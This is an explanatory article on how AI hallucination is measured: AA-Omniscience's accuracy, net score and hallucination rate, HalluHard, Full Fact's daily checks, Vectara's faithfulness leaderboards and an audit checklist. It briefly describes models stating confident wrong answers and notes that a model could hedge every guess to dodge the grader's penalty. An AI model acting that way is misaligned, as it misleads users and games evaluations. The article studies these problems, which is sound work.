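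OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other recognised sources, then revised or removed the bad ones. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so GPT-5 narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tested knowledge of a document rather than of Python. The team also tested models from several companies on the questions to make sure the questions were hard enough.

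The prompt asks for just the answer. It adds that if the model doesn't know, or needs more context or tools, admitting this is better than answering wrongly. A grader then puts each response into one of four groups. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, in million British thermal units per ton:

| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct |
| 25 | Partly correct |
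| 28.0 | Wrong |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value" | Not attempted |

Version 1.1 followed in October 2026. Artificial Analysis cut the test to 3,000 questions by removing those that had become too easy and the 600 it had published with the first version. It also added new questions, corrected faulty ones and used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed, so scores on the two versions can't be compared.

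### Three measures and their denominators

Let c, w, p and a be the numbers of correct, wrong, partly correct and unattempted answers, and N the total. The test has three measures:

- **Accuracy** = c / N
- **Net score** = 100 × (c − w) / N
- **Hallucination rate** = w / (w + p + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. It is 100 times the average reward from the previous section with a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

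The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers altogether. In the current table, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between the two, 12%, is the share of questions it got wrong. The other 9% are partly correct or unattempted. These 12% wrong answers give three very different error rates:

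| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| All questions | 12% |
| Questions it answered either correctly or wrongly | 13% |
| Questions it did not get right | 57% |

The last figure is the hallucination rate. It shows that when Fable didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining, not that more than half of all its answers are false. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the exact rate could be from about 51% to 63%.

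This hallucination rate is calculated over a different set of questions for each model, the ones it failed to answer correctly. For Fable, those are about 630 hard questions, while for a very weak model they are nearly the whole test. The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable learned to correctly answer 100 of the questions it currently declines or gets only partly right, and made no new mistakes. Its 360 wrong answers would then be out of 530 failures instead of 630, and its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 68%.

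This could even lower Fable's overall ranking. The company's Intelligence Index combines nine tests, with accuracy on AA-Omniscience counting for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. With these weights, the 100 extra correct answers would lower Fable's index score by about 0.2 points. The net score doesn't have this fault, as it would rise by 3.3.

### Choosing between knowledge and caution

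At medium effort, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate in the current table, 4%, so it answers at most about 4% of all questions wrongly. Its accuracy can't be much above 65%, or its net score would exceed the 64 of the third-placed entry, Fable 5.2 at high effort.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose that Carbon's accuracy is 60%, so that it answers about 1.6% of all questions wrongly. The table gives each model's score per 100 questions when a wrong answer cancels out a given number of right ones:

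| Right answers cancelled by each wrong one | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 60 |
| 1 | 67 | 58 |
| 2 | 55 | 57 |
| 5 | 19 | 52 |

Under this assumption, Carbon becomes the better choice once a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A lawyer who wants the name of a half-remembered case, and will look it up before citing it, should prefer Fable. Carbon would better suit a program that copies drug doses into a database without anyone checking them, although even a low error rate might be too high there.

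Carbon's tendency to abstain is also more useful when the model can search. If it abstains, it can look up the answer, which only takes extra time, but if it gives a confident wrong answer, it may not search at all. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues suggest using models with low hallucination rates, even if they recall fewer facts.

For someone who works in a single field, the scores for that field are more useful than the overall score. When the test began, the overall winner, Claude 4.1 Opus, led in only three of the six fields, which were law, software engineering and the humanities. GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and science.

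### How a model that knows little can come first

Small models can come close to the zero hallucination rate of a model that declines every question. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the first version of the test, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported that the model's net score of −1 was the best in its size class and that it declined most questions. Together, the rate and net score imply that it answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly.

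The larger MiniCPM5-2B attempted more of the questions (29%) and answered 8% of all questions correctly, for a net score of −12 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The table compares MiniCPM5-2B with Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort on the first version of the test. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and net scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
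|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% | 26% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | −12 | 22% | 71% |

MiniCPM5-2B is the more cautious model, and its hallucination rate is less than a third of Fable's. But the answers it does give are usually wrong, while Fable's are right about three times in four.

Another weakness of the net score is that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original study. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0. However, guessing would then raise a model's expected score whenever its confidence was above 33%, rather than 50%. The problem matters less now that the best models score far above zero.

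### What outside tests found after recent releases

AA-Omniscience tests factual claims, whereas the hallucination figure in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra probably concerns the model's own abilities. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by four points.

Astra had net scores of 43 and 44 at slightly lower effort settings. If its net score at maximum effort was similar, a hallucination rate of 51% implies an accuracy of about 62%, which would put Sol's accuracy at about 58%.

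| Estimated share of questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58% | 62% |
| Wrong | 39% | 19% |
| Partly correct or unattempted | 3% | 19% |

On these estimates, Astra gave about half as many wrong answers as Sol, and most of the improvement came from Astra declining questions that Sol would have got wrong. This is good evidence that Astra is more reliable on factual questions, though comparing releases can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

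Anthropic's models moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on AA-Omniscience and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Assuming the answers that Mythos 5 already gave stayed the same, about half of the additional answers were right. Accuracy alone would suggest that the model had improved, while the nearly unchanged net score would hide the increase in both right and wrong answers.

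Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a similar profile. It came first in accuracy and net score but only 15th by hallucination rate, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*. The test's launch post, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), had attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates and OpenAI's high position mainly to accuracy. By September 2026, Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was about 73% and Astra's was 51%. How readily a company's models guess can change within a year, so the company's reputation is an unreliable guide for buyers.

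### When a developer and an outsider get different scores

Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1, or 57 on the usual scale. Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, a 43. Anthropic used only the test's 600 public questions, while Artificial Analysis used all 6,000. The standard error with 600 questions is about three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 14-point difference.

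Fable's safety filters may account for part of the difference. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, when the filters block a request, an evaluator can count it as a failure or send it to an older Claude model. Artificial Analysis lists Fable with this fallback switched on, so an older model may have answered some of the questions about health or computer security. The two organisations may also have used different graders or settings.

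Contamination is another possibility. The first set of public questions had been online since November 2025 and the model's knowledge extends to June 2026, so the training data could have included the questions and their answers. Neither organisation reports a test that would distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic's comparison with Mythos 5 is more trustworthy than the score if any leak helped both models about equally.

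### How far to trust the test

**Filtering for difficulty tends to keep faulty questions**, because well-informed models fail any question whose answer key is wrong. Removing the easy questions for version 1.1 would have raised the share of faulty ones, although Artificial Analysis corrected some errors at the same time. If 3% of the keys were wrong, as OpenAI estimated for SimpleQA, and Fable 5.2 answered all of those questions correctly, its real error rate would be 9% instead of 12%, and its hallucination rate 50% instead of 57%.

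Using GPT-5 to write the questions may also favour OpenAI's models, because they may interpret its wording more easily. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using several models to write questions in future. They also note that all the questions are in English and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so a high score is weaker evidence that a model is reliable on, say, Brazilian tax law.

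**The grader can make mistakes.** Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as their original grader because it agreed with human marking better than three alternatives did. But some examples in its instructions conflict. In these examples, "100.2 million" is correct when the key is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the key is 28 million. An answer of 1.75 metres is also accepted for a height of 1.73, despite a rule that numbers must be right to the last significant figure.

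The instructions also treat some guesses as abstentions. If a model is asked who proposed a philosophical thought experiment and answers that "it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet", the response counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is correct. This seems fair when the hedge reflects real uncertainty. But a model could hedge every guess this way and avoid all penalties, though it would get no credit for the correct ones.

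Changing the grader seems to have had little effect on overall rankings. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved several of its tests to a newer grader and found that most models' Intelligence Index scores changed by less than a point. Scores on a single test can change more than this, because the index averages several tests.

**The prompt encourages abstention.** Most users don't tell a model that abstaining is better than answering wrongly, so its hallucination rate in ordinary use could be higher. The prompt also omits the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. One model may answer whenever it is 40% confident and another only above 80%, and both could be following the instruction, so differences in net score partly reflect how each model interprets the prompt. Stating the penalty, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would reduce this ambiguity.

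Asking for just the answer also hides how confident the model is. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. A closed-book test marks such an answer correct if it happens to be right, so the test can miss overconfidence that would mislead a user on another question.

**Scores vary little between runs.** Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on several models, and the standard deviation of the net score was below 0.005, or half a point if they measured it on a scale from −1 to 1. That figure excludes variation from the choice of questions. With 3,000 questions, this adds a standard error of about 1.2 points to Fable 5.2's net score, so a lead of one or two points over another company's model is weak evidence of a real difference.

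**Public and private scores match closely.** When it launched version 1.1, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. The public questions therefore give a good estimate of a model's overall score, though not of its score in a single field.

The match is weaker evidence that models will stay free of contamination. The new public questions had only just come out, so few models could have trained on them. For the first version, the team had also sampled the public questions so that scores on them would match those on the full set. And a correlation across 86 very different models could stay high even if one of them gained ten points from leaked answers. A better check is to compare each new model's public and private scores. A model that does much better on the public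 questions has probably trained on them.

Artificial Analysis can test only the models that companies release, but a developer can run the public questions on its own model immediately before and after an RL stage and publish all four counts for both versions.

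## Measuring hallucination in long answers and everyday use

A model that gives the right year for Emmy Noether's doctorate in a short answer may still get it wrong in a biography, where the date is one of 20 or more statements. People often ask chatbots for long answers like this. Evaluators can split such an answer into claims, as some of the training rewards do, and the hallucination rate then depends on what they count.

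### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose a biography includes the sentence "Noether studied at Erlangen, where she received her doctorate in 1907 under Paul Gordan." A language model splits the sentence into three claims, about the university, the year and the supervisor, because each could be false on its own. A grader then looks for evidence on each claim.

The usual tool for measuring hallucination in long answers is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which was released with LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. As Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) explain in *HalluHard*, SAFE has a model write a Google query for each claim, read the results and search again. After five rounds, the model decides whether the results support the claim. But SAFE uses only the short snippets on the results page. It may reject a true claim because the evidence is in a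 table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

The evaluator can then report the share of claims that are false, or the share of responses that contain at least one false claim. If each claim has a chance f of being false, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with n claims contains an error is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 2% of claims are false and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, chance of containing at least one false claim.

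| False claims | Answers with an error: 5 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

Errors often come in groups, because a model that mistakes Noether for someone else will get several facts wrong. If 2% of claims are false in 100 answers with 20 claims each, there are 40 false claims. These could be spread across 40 answers, or they could all be in ten answers with four errors each. Readers therefore can't reliably calculate the share of answers with errors from the share of false claims, or the reverse.

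Even the share of false claims depends on how it is calculated. Suppose one answer has one false claim out of five and another has one out of 45. Pooling all the claims gives a rate of 4%, but averaging the two answers' rates gives 11%.

The grader's mistakes matter most when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of false claims but also rejects 5% of true ones. If a model's real hallucination rate halves from 2% to 1%, the measured rate falls by only about 13%, from 6.7% to 5.9%, because most of the claims the grader rejects are true.

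### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI has published hallucination results for long answers on public prompts, on prompts it chose itself, and on conversations where users had reported errors.

The public prompts came from LongFact, which asks about concepts and objects, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. OpenAI reported GPT-5's results on both when it launched the model in August 2025. The table combines two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Each cell gives the rate without web search, then with it.

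| Model | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9%, no search | 1.1%, no search | 5.6%, no search |

Without search, o3's rate on all three sets was more than four times that of GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training. GPT-5's reasoning version was close to GPT-4o on LongFact and better on FActScore. So some reasoning models, but not all, do much worse than an older chat model on long answers.

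Researchers outside OpenAI wrote both sets of prompts, so anyone can repeat the test on models that are still available. They might get different rates, because the charts don't identify the grader and another grader could be stricter. Fan and colleagues point out that LongFact covers topics well documented online. A rate near 1% on such topics leaves little room for improvement and may not apply to obscure ones.

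OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) introduced a new default model for ChatGPT in May 2026. OpenAI reported that in internal evaluations, the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. On difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. OpenAI chose the prompts and didn't publish them or name the grader, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. It also didn't give either model's hallucination rate. A fall of 52.5% could be from 10% to 4.75% or from 1% to 0.475%, and the risk to someone asking about a drug dose would be very different in each case.

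OpenAI also made the new model's answers shorter. If "fewer hallucinated claims" is a count rather than a rate, part of the drop may come from the model making fewer claims overall.

An example in the same announcement shows another problem in counting. A user asks GPT-5.5 Instant whether some algebra looks right, but it contains a mistake. The model first approves the working, then finds that the solution doesn't satisfy the equation, identifies the mistake and solves the problem correctly. One grader might count the approval as a false claim, while another might ignore it because the model later corrects it. Models trained to check their own work may produce more answers like this, so a grader's instructions need a rule for them.

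For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI again used ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged, with identifying details removed. It measured how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the error the user had reported. OpenAI found substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest improvements at very low reasoning settings. It doesn't name the grader, and outsiders don't have the conversations. OpenAI warns the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations where hallucinations were especially likely.

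This way of choosing conversations can also favour the newer model. Suppose an older and a newer model are equally reliable, but each has its own weak spots. Each model makes mistakes only on its weak spots, which make up a tenth of all prompts, and it gets those wrong 80% of the time. If users flag the older model's errors and both models are retested on those prompts, the older model gets 80% wrong again. The newer one looks ten times better, with only 8% wrong, because only a tenth of those prompts are weak spots for it.

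How much this affected OpenAI's results depends on which models made the flagged errors, and OpenAI doesn't say. The comparison between Sol and Astra may be reasonably fair if all the errors came from models older than Sol, but it favours Astra, especially on the second measure, if many came from Sol. GPT-5.3 Instant was ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5.5 Instant replaced it, so the 37.3% comparison may well include errors that GPT-5.3 Instant made. A random sample of conversations would avoid the problem and include errors that users didn't notice.

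### HalluHard: following the citations

HalluHard is an independent test from researchers at EPFL, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and two other institutes. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the tested model answers, another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

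For the first three subjects, the grader checks whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. Unlike SAFE, this grader can open full web pages and PDFs, and it keeps searching until it has enough evidence or reaches five rounds. Programming answers seldom have citations, so the grader instead flags the whole response if its code tries to install a package, import a module or call a function that doesn't exist. The average across the four subjects therefore combines the share of hallucinated claims in three subjects with the share of flagged responses in programming.

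To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the first three subjects and checked up to five claims per response, or at most 1,500 claims per subject. They used all 200 programming questions, which produced 600 responses. These are the results for the two models tested both with and without search:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
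| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

These rates are far higher than OpenAI's. The reasoning version of GPT-5 averaged 64.8% on HalluHard without search, compared with 1.1% on LongFact's concept questions. HalluHard's questions are harder, often concerning obscure details, and its definition of a hallucination is stricter. If a model correctly describes a method but cites a paper that doesn't mention it, the claim counts as a hallucination, so the 64.8% is not the share of GPT-5's statements that were false. The figure is more relevant to a lawyer who needs usable citations than to someone who wants a general explanation.

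The grader is reasonably accurate, but the evidence is limited. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours marking more than 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The grader agreed with their joint verdict on 87.9%, and SAFE on 81.8%. The six-point gap between the grader and SAFE is only about seven claims. Nobody made the same comparison for law or medicine. Fan and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the grader, so it might make some of the same mistakes as the GPT models it marked.

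HalluHard also doesn't penalise a model for saying less. The grader can sample only claims that the model made, so a model that makes only a few safe claims will still have a low hallucination rate. Fan and colleagues argue that checking a fixed number of claims per response makes models with short and long answers comparable. It does stop long answers from dominating the result, but it doesn't remove the advantage of making fewer, safer claims.

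Unlike single questions, the conversations show how errors carry over from one answer to the next. In law, hallucination rates rose in later turns, apparently because the models built on their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers appeared again later. In programming, rates fell, perhaps because the questions moved from building something to fixing a particular function.

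The models in the study are now several releases old. Fan and colleagues have put the test online, so others can run newer models on it, but future models may also train on its questions.

### Whether web search helps

The evidence on search seems to conflict. OpenAI's charts show large gains from search on biographies, and Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with search reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, close to the limit set by errors in the answer key. But on HalluHard, the best model with search still hallucinated in about 30% of cases, and search seemed to make GPT-5.2 worse in law and Opus 4.5 worse in programming. It also seemed to make o4-mini worse on LongFact's concept questions.

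The two increases on HalluHard, of 2.1 and 3.3 points, may be due to chance. Each is less than one and a half standard errors, even if every claim or response is treated as independent. The improvements in research and medicine, between 22 and 56 points, are far too large to be due to chance. Search clearly helped these models on average, though perhaps not on every kind of question.

Search helped the models much more with finding real sources than with describing them correctly. On the research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results, so they could find the right paper without reading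 it. Opus also cited more encyclopedia pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which could explain part of Opus's advantage because web pages are easier to open and describe.

Search therefore helps most when the answer is a single fact on an accessible page. A user who checks only that the links work in a long, detailed answer will miss most of the remaining errors.

Reasoning before answering had less consistent effects. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning modes had almost the same average. More reasoning tended to produce longer answers with more references, which gave the models more chances to make a mistake.

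Fan and colleagues also gave models 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and papers and others about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. A model may have seen just enough about an obscure paper to make a guess worthwhile, which would fit Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives. GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. These mixed results are further evidence that reasoning does not always cause the loss of abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found.

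### Asking the same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots on the kind of public information that people use to make decisions. According to its *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity started the project after a 2026 trial in which models made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims.

The charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. For the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, consistency from day to day, and balance on democratically important questions.

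Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave old figures or policies as current, and several described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A closed-book test of settled facts would miss both faults. An out-of-date answer may have been true when the model's training data was collected, so rewarding accuracy during training may not prevent it. The model needs to search, or at least recognise that the answer could have changed.

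Full Fact marked the answers independently of the companies and published its questions, reference answers and analysis, so others can check its judgements. They can't recreate a past day's answers from a chatbot that has since changed. Asking the same questions every day can reveal inconsistency, but it doesn't add new topics. Even a chatbot that answered all 22 questions correctly every day could plausibly fail up to about 13% of similar questions. These results are more useful for identifying kinds of error than for ranking chatbots or estimating an overall hallucination rate.

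### Staying faithful to a supplied document

When a user supplies a letter and asks for a summary, the grader only has to check whether the letter supports each statement in the summary, and doesn't need to search the web. The same kind of check works for *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and passes them to the model with the question.

Vectara, a company that sells software of this kind, has run a public leaderboard since 2023. The company uses its own detection model, HHEM, to estimate how often language models add unsupported statements. Vectara later replaced the documents with a larger and harder set because the old one no longer reflected what current models could do. Comparing scores from before and after that change can't show whether a model improved.

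Automatic detection is the weak point of this approach. Vectara's *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes limitations in existing detectors and introduces FaithJudge, a language-model grader that uses a varied pool of hallucinations marked by people. A second leaderboard uses FaithJudge to grade summaries, question answering and text generated from data. The human-marked examples should help the grader recognise subtle errors, but it may still miss unfamiliar types.

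A good score on these tests is weak evidence about factual recall, because a model passes if it copies a false statement from the document and fails if it silently corrects the error. Copying a few sentences word for word would also give a very low hallucination rate but a poor summary, so the rate is best read alongside a measure of how much of the document the summary covers.

### Tests from a company that sells models

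Google DeepMind has published two relevant tests, and Google sells the Gemini models that compete on them. The first, the FACTS suite, measures factual accuracy, including accuracy with a search tool. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out the conflict of interest, since a Google model ranked first. It also lists several safeguards. Google used outside data from Wikipedia and Brave's search engine, documented its method, kept some questions private and agreed to accept models from other companies. But Google holds the private questions, so outsiders have to trust it not to share them with its training teams.

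The second test is newer and repeatedly asks easy questions, which most people could answer without special knowledge. Kelly (2026) announced it on 24 November 2026 in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related questions. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

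The main measure, family pass⁴, is the chance that four answers within a family are all correct, whereas family pass@4 is the chance that at least one is. The top five of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and 100% on family pass@4, but 80.5% to 92.4% on family pass⁴. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

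Most of this drop would be expected even if errors were independent. A model that is right 98% of the time would then give four correct answers in a row 0.98⁴ = 92.2% of the time, almost exactly the leader's score. The lower figure measures the risk for someone who needs every answer in a series to be right, but it isn't evidence of a separate fault. Rojas writes that the best model still fails on roughly one in 13 easy questions, but that is the share of families with a failure. The error rate for a single question is much lower.

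A competitor's models took the first two places on Google's test, so it doesn't obviously favour its maker. The question selection may have helped OpenAI slightly. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five older models got it wrong in four attempts. Two of those models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so more of the questions may target weaknesses in Google's and Anthropic's models. With 136 families, the leader's score has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

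Humanity's First Exam measures consistency more than hallucination. Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting mugs, account for 73% of the wrong answers, and these differ from fabrications such as an invented court case. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text. Google has made about 20% of the prompts public, so outsiders can check them.

### Auditing a claim of "half as many hallucinations"

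Suppose a developer gives 500 prompts to a model before and after an RL stage and announces that hallucinations have halved. These invented results would support the announcement:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts declined | 20 | 90 | +70 |
| Claims made | 10,000 | 6,000 | −40% |
| True claims | 9,600 | 5,800 | −40% |
| False claims | 400 | 200 | −50% |
| False claims as a share of all claims | 4.0% | 3.3% | −17% |
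| Answers with at least one false claim | 200 | 130 | −35% |
| The same, as a share of prompts answered | 42% | 32% | −24% |

An auditor can work through the claim in six steps.

1. **Half of what?** Ask for the counts in the table for both models. Here, the number of false claims halved mainly because the model said less, and the share of false claims fell by only a sixth. Ask for the starting rate too, since halving 40% and halving 0.4% have very different practical value.

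2. **On which questions?** Find out who chose them and whether they selected them because an earlier model had failed. A random sample of real requests is best for estimating everyday reliability. If the developer used only flagged conversations, ask which model produced the errors, and test both models on errors flagged by users of a third.

3. **With search or without?** Test both models each way and record how often each one searches. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant is also better at deciding when to use web search, so some of its improvement could come from looking up more answers. Users would still benefit, but not when search is unavailable.

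4. **At what cost in abstention?** Count the declined prompts and the true claims that disappeared. In the example, the model declined 70 more prompts and made 3,800 fewer true claims. That may be a good exchange for legal advice and a bad one for help with homework. Asking both models for a best guess on the declined prompts shows how many good answers the caution cost.

5. **Graded by whom?** Use the same grader and instructions for both models, and hide which model wrote each answer. People should then check a random sample of accepted and rejected claims from each model. If the grader rejects more true claims from one model than from the other, correct for this or mark more answers by hand. A grader from another company reduces the risk that it shares the tested model's mistakes.

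6. **Confirmed by which outside test?** Choose one that measures the same thing. AA-Omniscience suits claims about facts recalled from memory, HalluHard suits cited answers, and Vectara's leaderboards suit summaries of supplied documents. If none has results for both models, run both on its public questions. The sample has to be large enough. An audit needs about 430 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% in the share of answers with an error, and about 2,300 to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt can reduce these numbers.
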